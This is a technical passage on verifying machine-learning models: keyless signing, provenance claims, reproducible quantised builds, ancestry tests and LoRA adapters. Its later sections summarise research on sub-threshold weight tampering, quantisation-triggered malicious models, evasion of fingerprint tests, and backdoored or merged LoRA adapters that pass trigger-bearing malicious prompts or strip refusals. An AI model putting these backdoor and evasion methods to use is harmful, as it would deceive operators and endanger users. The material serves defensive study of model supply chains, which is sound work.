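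A valid signature does not protect files that the publisher left out of the manifest, and it does not cover a quantised copy, because its bytes differ from those of the signed original.

### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

OMS accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates from a company's own authority and self-signed certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a fourth option, keyless signing, as the default. The name is slightly misleading, since there is still a key, but the signer uses it once and doesn't have to keep it:

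1. The developer logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts. The provider issues a token that names the account. An automated training job can have an account of its own and do the same.
2. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
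4. The tool signs the manifest, and a transparency log records the signature and certificate.
5. The tool stores the certificate and the log's proof of the entry with the model. It no longer needs the private key.

The certificate has expired by the time most users download the model. They can still verify the signature, because the log entry shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

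The organisation with 50 adapters could use this to sign each week's batch from its training pipeline, with no long-lived key for an intruder to copy. The public log shows who signed something and when, which some companies may not want. OMS also works with private Sigstore installations, but outsiders can't monitor their logs.

### When an account or a service is compromised

Keyless signing removes the stored key but adds several parties that the verifier has to trust:

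| Trusted party | What the verifier relies on | What an attacker in control could do |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's account | Only the publisher can log in | Sign as that publisher |
| The identity provider | It issues tokens only to an account's owner | Sign as any account the provider vouches for |
| The certificate authority | It issues certificates only for genuine tokens | Get a certificate in anyone's name |
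| The transparency log | It shows everyone the same complete record, with correct times | Hide a fraudulent signature from those looking for it |

The last two are trust anchors in the strict sense. The verifier's software must have the authority's root certificate and the log's public key before it can check anything, so the operator also trusts whoever distributes that software. The OMS tool asks for the identity provider's name as well as the account's, because a second provider might vouch for the same email address for a different person.

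If an attacker takes over the publisher's account, the certificate authority issues a genuine certificate and every check passes. The attack leaves an entry in the log that the publisher didn't make. Sigstore claims that monitoring the log means a rogue insider cannot release models in the company's name. That seems too strong, because the log records the signature without preventing it. Someone at the company has to be watching the log, and servers may load the model before that person notices the entry.

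Recovering from the attack is also difficult. A publisher can revoke an ordinary key if it is stolen, but revocation doesn't help here because the attacker's key was disposable. Rejecting everything signed by the account would also block the legitimate releases, so operators would have to reject particular digests, or all signatures made while the attacker had access.

Gan and Ghodsi, whose GPU hashing system also builds on Sigstore, assume that the system of keys and certificates is secure. This assumption is reasonable in a paper about speed, but an operator can't make it.

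### Three kinds of signed claim

CoSAI treats a signature as a way to attribute a claim to someone. The recipient first decides whether to trust that person or organisation, and only then looks at the claim. It describes three kinds:

| Claim | What the signer asserts | What the recipient can check | What depends on the signer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | Whether the files match the digest | Whether these files deserve the name X |
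| Provenance | Process P made model X from inputs I | Whether the files, and any published inputs, match their digests | Whether P really ran, and whether I is complete |
| Property | Model X has a certain property, such as a test score | Sometimes the property itself | How the signer chose and ran the test |

When a signed claim includes a model's score on a test dataset, consumers can be sure only that the signer claimed that score. A careless or dishonest signer can sign a wrong one. CoSAI goes further and writes that consumers can be assured of the model's performance if the signed claim includes it.

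Property claims are often easier to check than provenance claims. The organisation can probably repeat a published benchmark on its own servers in a day or so, but it could not realistically repeat the training of a 70-billion-parameter model. A repeated test can still mislead, for example if the developer trained the model on the test questions.

Anyone, not just the developer, can add a signed claim about a model. An operator could accept test results from an independent auditor but accept releases only from the developer. This is safer than using one list of trusted signers for everything, because someone who steals the auditor's account can't use it to release a model.

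### What SLSA and in-toto add

A plain OMS signature is an integrity claim. To make a provenance claim, the signer must describe the process as well as the result. In-toto is a framework in which each party in a supply chain records the step it carried out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of specifications for secure software builds, uses in-toto statements as its records. Gan and Ghodsi explain that SLSA lets the recipient of a program check the inputs and code that went into it.

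A provenance statement for one of the organisation's adapters could give the digests of the base model, the training data, the container that ran the training and the finished adapter. The servers could then accept an adapter only if the training pipeline had signed its statement and the organisation had approved the base model and the container. An adapter that an employee trained on a laptop and signed from a personal account would fail this check, even if the organisation trusts that employee to sign other things.

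The statements also form a chain. If one statement lists a digest as its output and the next lists the same digest as an input, the recipient knows that both are about the same file. A gap in the chain means that nobody has vouched for what happened at that point.

SLSA's stricter levels require the build service, rather than the developer, to generate the provenance statement, so a developer who wants to lie also has to subvert the service. CoSAI similarly argues that to hide their involvement, attackers must compromise both the systems that make the model and the systems behind the signature. This separation helps less when one company runs both.

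Tools for signed provenance are less developed for models than for ordinary software. In September 2025, CoSAI still described signed provenance as a future feature of the OpenSSF library.

### Making a training record checkable

A sceptic can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the stated inputs and comparing the resulting bytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives three reasons why this is hard for machine learning: training involves randomness, depends on large datasets, and uses hardware-specific optimisations. Cost is another obstacle, since few organisations could afford to repeat a large training run to check a signature.

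Some weaker checks are more realistic:

- The developer can publish a digest of the training data before training starts. This doesn't prove that the training used the data, but the developer can't choose a more flattering dataset afterwards.
- The developer can sign intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor with access to the data could then repeat one short stretch and see whether it leads from one checkpoint to roughly the next.
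- An independent computing provider can sign a record of which program and data it ran. The recipient then relies on the provider instead of the developer.
- Secure hardware can sign a record of what it loaded. Spoczynski and Melara plan to use this for their own integrity checks, but they list hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on a new Intel technology for connecting protected virtual machines to GPUs.

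The checkpoint method appears the most useful of these for someone who distrusts the developer, since it tests the training itself. It also requires the most, because the auditor needs the data and the developer must keep many large files. The auditor must also allow for small numerical differences, which could let a dishonest developer hide some changes.

A single record can easily mix checkable and uncheckable claims, as one proposal shows. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and their deployment to each answer the model gives. The training-data record contains the root of a hash tree over all the documents. In the paper's example of 15 million documents, the developer could prove that one of them is in the tree by supplying 24 digests, or 768 bytes, without revealing the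 rest.

That proof is sound, but it shows only that the document was on the developer's list. The developer might also have trained on other data. The record also has fields for whether all the documents are licensed and how many a poison screening flagged, but a recipient can't check either from it. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model of any size. In this example, that would be one document in 60,000, so a bare statement that screening found nothing is weak evidence.

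The proposal has little formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Its only author is from a company called CyberSecAI, and its "Standards Track" label is the status he hopes it will get. The draft's expiry date, 2 October 2026, has passed.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an established standards group best known for signed histories of photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same format to models. A model's record lists its "ingredients", such as datasets, with a digest for each, and a fine-tuned model's record includes its base model and the extra training data. C2PA also suggests a separate record for each checkpoint, naming the previous one, which would suit the kind of audit described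 above.

This advice on using an existing format is optional for developers, and it leaves some matters, including combinations of several models, to future guidance. CoSAI considered C2PA's format for OMS but found that it did more than a model signature needs. Like any other provenance claim, a list of ingredients can also be incomplete, because the signer can leave one out.

### What signing costs for large models

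Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a model. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, signing the record itself took 9 milliseconds when it contained one digest and 38 milliseconds when it contained a digest for each of a model's 932 layers.

The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, takes up 8.6 GB. Ordinary hashing on a workstation with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, or about 330 MB per second at the slowest. At that speed, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. But that method hashes everything in sequence, while OMS can hash files in parallel. With one core for each of the 30 weight shards, hashing at the same speed per core would take about 15 seconds, if the disk could deliver more than 9 GB per second.

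GPUs are faster still. With SHA-256, an NVIDIA A100 hashed GPT2-XL 52 times as fast as the processor did. The earlier 269-fold speedup, the largest for a hash tree, was on an RTX A6000. If the 26 seconds was also for SHA-3, the A6000 took about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 GB per second. Lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together instead of combining them in a tree, was up to 500 times as fast on a GPU as in the researchers' own processor version, which they used for comparison because Sigstore doesn't support the method. Memory can be a problem, because one design first copies the whole model within the GPU, which took another 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. The fastest design needed only 54 MB extra.

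Gan and Ghodsi's system gains this speed by hashing the weights as they are arranged in GPU memory, so its digests differ from those of the files on disk. An operator can't use it to check an ordinary OMS manifest unless the publisher has also signed the GPU digests. When signing, the system copies the private key into GPU memory. Since signing takes only milliseconds, a publisher would do better to keep the key in a dedicated security device and use the GPU only for hashing.

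Spoczynski and Melara claim that GPU hashing reduces the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They base this mainly on memory bandwidth figures, so it is more an estimate than a measurement. The baseline of minutes also looks too slow, because they estimate elsewhere that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, which implies 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB.

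More seriously, the paper's sample code hashes the model file and then opens the same path again to load it, which leaves the gap between checking and loading that the paper aims to close. The code also reports a model as verified when the user supplies no signer's key.

A start-up check that takes between fifteen seconds and seven minutes does not seem a serious burden for a server that runs for days. The delay matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

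### Who signs

The clearest case of adoption is NVIDIA, which states in CoSAI's paper that every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. It calls NGC the first major model hub to do so. If NVIDIA signs Meta's model there, the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but the operator still has to trust that NVIDIA received the right ones from Meta.

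Signing was extremely rare on Hugging Face when it was last compared with other registries. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) examined 2.02 million commits made there in 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face's website marked only 296 of those as valid. Outsiders couldn't check the signatures themselves because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys and declined the researchers' request for access. These figures predate OMS and count signatures on individual commits. A model can mix signed and unsigned commits, so even a valid commit signature might not cover the whole release.

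| Registry | What it holds | Share signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Of the four registries, only Maven Central required signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no evidence that well-known attacks or new security standards led more people to sign, so model signing will probably remain uncommon until the large hubs require it or do it automatically. Nearly all the signature validity problems on Maven Central and PyPI involved public keys, such as keys that had expired or that the researchers couldn't find. Keyless signing should prevent many of these problems. Docker Hub's perfect validity score also suggests that good tools help, since its signing tool prevents anyone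 from uploading a bad signature.

A much newer count, *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026), found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion Git commits, most of which have nothing to do with models. Most people who made the signed commits never set up a key. GitHub automatically signs changes that users make on its website, and two shared platform keys account for 95.9% of all links between authors and keys. Only 0.74% of authors had a personal signing key.

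Sigstore suggests that model hubs could sign models during upload if the publisher hasn't. This would quickly raise the share of models that are signed and would protect files after they reach the hub. But an operator who distrusts the hub would gain almost nothing, because a compromised hub could also sign altered files.

### Who verifies

These figures all measure signing, but a signature offers no protection until someone checks it. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, when an organisation selects it for deployment and when someone uses it to make another model. With Sigstore, users can either verify a model themselves or trust the result that the hub displays.

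A user who trusts the result of the hub's check is relying on the name rule again, because an intruder who controls the hub can display a passing result beside an altered file. CoSAI accepts that a hub's check adds little for consumers, who should verify the model themselves anyway, though it helps the hub find damaged or suspicious uploads.

The organisation also has to find out which identity to expect. If it copies the signer's name from the model's page on the hub, a dishonest hub can change both the page and the signature. The publisher's website or a contract is a better source, and the organisation needs to look it up only once, because the identity should stay the same for later releases.

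Unsigned models are the hardest case because an attacker who can't forge an OMS signature can delete the signature file, and a loader that accepts unsigned models will still load the altered weights. CoSAI advises systems to "gracefully degrade" their checks when a partner supports only basic signing. This is practical while so few publishers sign their models, but an attacker can exploit it by making a signed model look unsigned.

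The organisation can avoid this by recording which publishers sign their releases. A missing signature on a recent NVIDIA model from NGC should then stop the deployment, while an unsigned model from a small publisher could go to manual review. If the reviewer approves the model, the organisation can pin its digests or add its own signature to the manifest, and the servers never have to accept an unsigned file.

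## Quantised, merged and fine-tuned copies of a signed model

The developer's signature covers the full-precision weights, W, but many operators run a smaller quantised copy, Q, that a third party made from them. The third party's own signature on Q shows who published it but not whether it is a faithful copy of W.

The direct way to check whether a model was derived from W is to repeat the conversion and compare the resulting bytes (re-derivation). When nobody can repeat the conversion, statistical tests may still reveal traces of W in the model's weights or answers, but this is weaker evidence.

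### Reproducible builds and quantised models

Re-derivation already works for much ordinary software. A build is reproducible if compiling the same source in a recorded environment always gives identical bytes. According to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release are reproducible.

A quantised model depends on more than W:

| Input | What it determines | Where a rebuilder can get it |
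|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | The numbers to round | The publisher's or developer's repository |
| Recipe | How many bits each tensor gets | The quantised file's header |
| Calibration file | Which weights matter most, judged on sample text | Only the publisher |
| Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | The parts of the file that aren't weights | The quantised file |
| Build environment | How the quantising program does its arithmetic | Usually nowhere |

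Liu and Tsai measured how many popular GGUF models an outsider could check in this way. Their independent verifiability rate is

$$\frac{\text{files that a third party can re-derive bit for bit}}{\text{files evaluated}}$$

A file qualified only if its publisher disclosed every input, including the build environment. The researchers sampled 198 repositories in August 2026. They scored one file from each, and none of the files qualified.

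The zero is partly due to the file format, since GGUF has no field for the build environment. They therefore also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards listed the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program that does the quantising, but none listed the compiler or processor type.

Most of the other ingredients were available. For 148 of the 198 repositories, an outsider could get both the source weights and any calibration file. This is an upper bound because it counts the weights of any base model the repository names, and a fine-tuned model's base isn't its exact source. The count drops to 111 if the repository itself must supply a full-precision GGUF file.

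### Rebuilding eight files

A rebuilder can also guess the missing settings and check whether the digests match. Liu and Tsai tried this with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories, all belonging to bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. They compared only the weight data, because the quantising program writes local file paths into the metadata.

| Information supplied | Files matched on x86 | Files matched on arm64 |
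|---|---|---|
| What the model card gives | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe and a compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully describe the quantisation recipe. The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard 4-bit recipe does. The researchers repeated the test on all 23 available formats of the smallest model. They reproduced none of them from the label alone, but all 23 on x86 with the full recipe.

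One 4-bit file failed on both kinds of processor. It was made with an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six configurations, and none matched. Two 8-bit files failed only on arm64, because of a single tensor containing blocks of zeros. The two processors store different codes for those blocks, but the codes stand for the same numbers, so the model is unchanged.

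The calibration file was harder to replace. The researchers recomputed one from the same text with the stated version of llama.cpp, and none of its 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a quantised copy therefore has to release the calibration file.

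These tests started from the publisher's own full-precision file, which might already differ from the developer's release. For one further repository, Liu and Tsai also repeated the conversion from the developer's release to the full-precision file and got identical bytes. But they never matched that repository's 4-bit file, so they have not yet traced a published 4-bit file all the way back to a developer's weights.

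### Why honest rebuilds differ

Computers round numbers after most arithmetic steps, and compilers can choose where the rounding happens, so the same calculation can have more than one legitimate answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. If the machine rounds the product to 1.51 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it does both steps as one operation and rounds only at the end, which is called floating-point contraction, the answer is 0.0029.

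Such small differences matter because of how llama.cpp quantises. It divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale, so that each weight is roughly the scale times a small whole number. To choose the scale, it tries several candidates and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, which can then change the whole numbers stored for that block.

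Liu and Tsai quantised one model into four formats on an arm64 and an x86 machine. With default settings, three of the four outputs differed between the machines. The fourth format, which doesn't search for a scale, matched. After they turned off floating-point contraction in the compiler, all four matched.

Turning it off made almost no difference in a test on one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which is small enough to be chance. Another developer had already proposed the setting as llama.cpp's default, and the proposal was still open in September 2026.

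When two quantised copies of the same model differ, the differences are in the weights. A tool can't strip them out before comparing the files, as it can with the timestamps and folder names that usually differ between software builds. People who quantise a model therefore have to use a setting that gives the same result everywhere, or record their environment well enough for someone else to copy it.

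### How much tampering the differences could hide

If honest rebuilds never matched exactly, a verifier might accept small differences. Liu and Tsai examined how safe that would be, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In one comparison, variation without tampering changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the tensor's weights. Tampering with a 4-bit code moves it by at least one step, which typically shifts the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations. A verifier could therefore count only the weights that move by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

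However, honest rebuilds in different environments changed up to 0.19% of the weights by more than that. A verifier who doesn't know the environment has to accept that much variation, so about two million of the 1.1 billion weights could be altered without detection. If the verifier knows the environment but can't reproduce it, the number falls to about 200,000.

Those figures are for an attacker who alters weights at random. One who chose the weights with the smallest steps could hide about 4.7 million changes, though each would have little effect. More worryingly, the researchers changed a model's answer with edits that all stayed below the threshold. They altered only the stored numbers for one word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This worked on two prompts and failed on a third. The demonstration is small, but it shows that a file can be numerically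 close to an untampered one and still give a different answer.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem. If a file has $N$ blocks, $m$ of them altered, and the verifier re-derives $k$ blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

$$1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the verifier needs to check roughly 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the attacker has altered only one block, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance, which saves little work over checking all of it.

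Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact comparison. The quantiser would sign a manifest containing the recipe, the build environment, and the digests of W and the calibration file. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post the results in a transparency log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. Existing formats for provenance statements could hold this information, but none of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires all of it.

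It would be simpler for the organisation with the 70-billion-parameter model to quantise the signed weights itself. It then has no third-party copy to verify, and two employees can make the file on separate machines and compare digests. This also avoids a gap in the evidence, because the researchers did not test bitsandbytes, the format of Unsloth's 4-bit copy, or any model larger than 14 billion parameters. However, the organisation loses the benefit of any extra care the third party took in choosing the recipe and calibration text.

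### Attacks that appear after quantisation

Re-derivation can show that Q is a faithful conversion of W, but W may be malicious. Many full-precision values round to the same 4-bit code, so two models can behave differently before quantisation and become identical after it. An attacker can use this to prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantises it. Liu and Tsai cite several papers that demonstrate such attacks, including *Mind the Gap*, which covers GGUF files. They ran that paper's public code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but they describe the trial as only preliminary.

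This kind of model would pass every check described so far, because the developer's signature is valid, the quantiser is honest and a rebuilder gets the same bytes. Its full-precision version would also pass safety tests. An organisation that makes its own 4-bit copy is just as exposed, so it should test the 4-bit file and not rely on results for the original.

Similarly, the signed manifest would show which calibration file the quantiser used, but not whether the quantiser had chosen its contents to do harm.

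Some researchers have proposed defences that round the weights differently to disrupt hidden behaviour. These defences conflict with re-derivation, because the resulting file no longer matches the standard conversion. An operator could use both if the defence were deterministic and the manifest recorded its settings.

### Merged and fine-tuned models

A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Someone with the same inputs, settings and software should be able to repeat that calculation, although rounding could make the results differ here too. The same applies to merging an adapter into its base model.

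Fine-tuning is a form of training, which is much harder to repeat exactly. Without a trustworthy provenance statement, an operator has to look in the fine-tuned model itself for evidence of where it came from.

### Evidence of ancestry in the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models started from separate random weights. It relies on the order of the hidden units, the small calculating elements in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because rearranging the units and their connections doesn't change the model's output. Random initialisation sets the order, and ordinary fine-tuning preserves it. Unit 17 in a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 17 in its parent, whereas the most similar unit in an unrelated model could be anywhere in the layer.

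The test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each hidden unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Write $\pi(i)$ for the unit paired with unit $i$.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order. For $h$ units, the rank correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

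4. Convert $r$ into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

With four units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4 gives $r = 1$, and the pairing 3, 1, 4, 2 gives $r = 0$. Real layers have thousands of units, so an unrelated model is extremely unlikely to get a high $r$ by chance. The p-values are exact as long as one of the models was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. A tester who accepts only p-values below 0.001 will wrongly link about one in a thousand pairs of unrelated models.

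Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. In the results for Llama 2, every related model had a p-value below about $10^{-307}$, while the unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

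Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this test by rearranging the hidden units after fine-tuning, so the researchers devised a second test. In many language models, two sets of weights feed the same hidden units, and rearranging one set requires rearranging the other in the same way. The second test pairs up the two models' hidden units using each set separately, then checks whether the two pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, but it separated all the related model pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It also worked after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers from scratch, and it can compare models of different sizes.

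Neither test can distinguish a parent and its child from two children of the same parent. Both also classify a distilled model, which is trained to imitate another model's outputs, as independent if it started from its own random weights.

### Evidence of ancestry in the answers

If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't examine its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare answers instead. They give both models the same random prompts and calculate how often the next token (roughly, the next word) matches:

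$$\mu = \frac{\text{prompts on which both models give the same next token}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

Unrelated models also give matching outputs on many prompts, so a high match rate alone doesn't show that one model descends from another. The tester also measures how often the suspect's outputs match those of control models that are not its ancestors. A two-proportion z-test then checks whether the suspect matches its suspected parent significantly more often than it matches each control. The method adjusts for the number of comparisons to keep the total risk of a false positive at 5%.

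For example, suppose a suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 37%. The p-value is about 0.08 with 1,000 prompts, which isn't significant, but below 0.01 with 3,000.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real relationships. Adding prompts helped it find more relatives but also produced more false alarms, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to ancestry. The 5% limit covers only chance differences in match rates. Two unrelated medical models might agree unusually often because they learned from similar texts, and using more prompts will not correct that.

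The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, more than 90% of the relationships reported in the more varied of the two test collections were wrong. A coding model, for instance, needs other coding models as controls.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a parent and its child do. The paper's alternative test uses the order of the training data. Models tend to memorise later examples better, so a model derived from the original should predict those examples slightly better. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model's predictions should show no such pattern beyond chance. The test again gives exact p-values, which were around $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six of more than 40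 fine-tuned models. However, the tester needs a record of the training order, which few people outside the developer are likely to have.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models using multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does, much as historians use shared copying errors to work out which manuscripts came from which. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones.

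### Evading the tests

Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the suspect model's owner hasn't adapted it to defeat the test, but a determined owner might. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated all ten of the model identification methods tested, while keeping the models useful.

Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder to defeat. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes an attacker who knows exactly how a test works and trains the model to fail it. The attack worked on the attacker's own questions but much less well on the tester's private ones. For one model, a stronger attack brought little further benefit and badly damaged the model's performance.

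Methods that examine weights must also handle other disguises. *FNF* (2026) notes that rearranging and rescaling the weights defeats simple comparisons without affecting the model's outputs. Changing the architecture can defeat other comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, reuses Mistral-7B's weights but has 48 layers instead of 32. *SELF* (2025) uses mathematical properties of the weights that are meant to survive such disguises, and its results suggest that they also survive quantisation and fine-tuning. That would make the method more relevant to 4-bit copies, although an opponent who studies it is harder to withstand than a fixed list of changes.

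### Ancestry is not safety

Most of these tests were made for developers who suspect that someone has copied their model and is hiding it. An operator usually has a publisher who openly says that a model comes from Llama, and wants to know what else the publisher did to it. A good ancestry test gives the same result despite those changes. If it can still identify Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, it will also identify it after someone adds a backdoor. A positive result for the organisation's 4-bit copy would only confirm its ancestry, which nobody doubted.

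A negative result can be more useful than a positive one. If a model is labelled a light fine-tune of Llama but a reliable weight test finds no connection, either the label is wrong or someone has disguised the weights, and both are good reasons not to load it. A negative result from a test based on answers is weaker evidence, because such tests miss some models that are related.

Ancestry tests are also useful after someone finds a fault in a base model. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using theirs to find which of a company's other models derive from the faulty one. At the detection rates they report, the test would miss 10 to 20 of every 100 derived models, so the company would still need records of which base each model came from.

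## Adapters

A fine-tuned model contains its base model's weights in altered form, whereas an adapter contains only the changes. The server applies these changes to whatever base model it has loaded. Nearly all shared adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted the adapters on Hugging Face for four popular models and found that at least 92% of each model's adapters used LoRA.

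### Low-rank arithmetic

Let $W$ be one of the base model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. A LoRA adapter leaves $W$ alone and supplies two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The served weights are

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The adapter's rank is $r$. The software multiplies $BA$ by a scale, usually $\alpha/r$, and reads $\alpha$ from the adapter's configuration file.

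For a layer of width 8,192, $W$ has 8,192 × 8,192 parameters, or about 67 million. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 131,072 each, or about 262,000 together, which is 0.4% as many as $W$. A rank-16 adapter for all the main matrices of Llama 3.3 70B has about 207 million parameters and takes up 414 MB at two bytes per parameter, so the organisation's 50 adapters come to about 21 GB a week.

For an input $x$, the server can calculate $Wx$ as usual and then add the scaled value of $B(Ax)$, where $Ax$ is only 16 numbers long, without ever computing $W'$. One copy of the base model in GPU memory can therefore serve all 50 adapters. Merging each adapter into its own copy of the weights would produce 7 TB of files every week.

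### Two valid signatures on an unsigned model

Suppose Meta has signed $W$ and the organisation has signed $A$ and $B$. Both signatures can be valid even though nobody has examined or signed $W'$, the model that answers users.

A toy model with a single weight shows how this can go wrong. The weight is 0.50 in the base model, and the model misbehaves if it rises above 0.85. One adapter adds 0.20 and another adds 0.25. Each is safe alone, giving 0.70 and 0.75. But the model misbehaves in any of these cases:

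- Someone loads both adapters, giving 0.95.
- Someone doubles the first adapter's scale, giving 0.90.
- Someone applies the first adapter to a different base model whose weight is 0.70, giving 0.90.

The matrices in the adapter files are the same in all three cases. Doubling the scale takes one edit to the configuration file, which a signature over the weight file alone would not cover. A server setting can also change the result. In vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, an operator can restrict adapters to certain types of matrix, and the engine then ignores the rest of each adapter (*LoRA Adapters*, vLLM documentation).

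The method of combination matters too. Adding $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ to $W$ gives the intended sum. If a tool instead adds the two $A$ matrices together and the two $B$ matrices together, the product is

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1,$$

and neither adapter's author has tested the last two terms.

The order of addition makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it can change the bytes of a merged file. Order matters more when quantisation is one of the steps. Merging an adapter into the 16-bit weights and then rounding to 4 bits gives a different model from applying the adapter to the organisation's existing 4-bit copy, so tests of one don't fully cover the other.

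### Backdoors in single and merged adapters

Even a small adapter can contain a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model filter out malicious prompts. When about 4% of the training examples were poisoned, the filter passed every malicious prompt that contained a secret phrase. It still classified 95.7% of ordinary prompts correctly, the same as an adapter trained on clean data.

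Lelle also tried to detect the backdoors. One test ran each adapter on a set of sample phrases and checked for unusual responses. It identified every poisoned adapter when some of the samples resembled the secret phrase, and 83% to 87% of them, without false alarms, when none did. A second test used only the weights. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on a 7-billion-parameter model it ranked a poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper is a single-author preprint about one narrow task, so the detection rates may not carry over to a general assistant.

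Attackers don't have to train a new backdoor for every useful adapter. Liu, Zhong and colleagues trained backdoors once and merged them into existing adapters with no further training. They measured Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task:

| Task | Score with the clean adapter | Score after the merge | How often the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
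| Programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |

The model scored 70.4 on commonsense reasoning without an adapter, so the infected adapter was still well worth using for that task. The programming adapter lost a fifth of its score, which a careful user might notice. The merging method also matters, as the commonsense backdoor worked only 55% of the time with the simplest method. On Mistral-7B, with a different set of triggers, the success rate for that task ranged from 60% to 83%.

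*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a repeat of this attack on smaller models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of harmful test prompts before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. The survey's results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reveal little about the attack because that model refused almost nothing before the merge.

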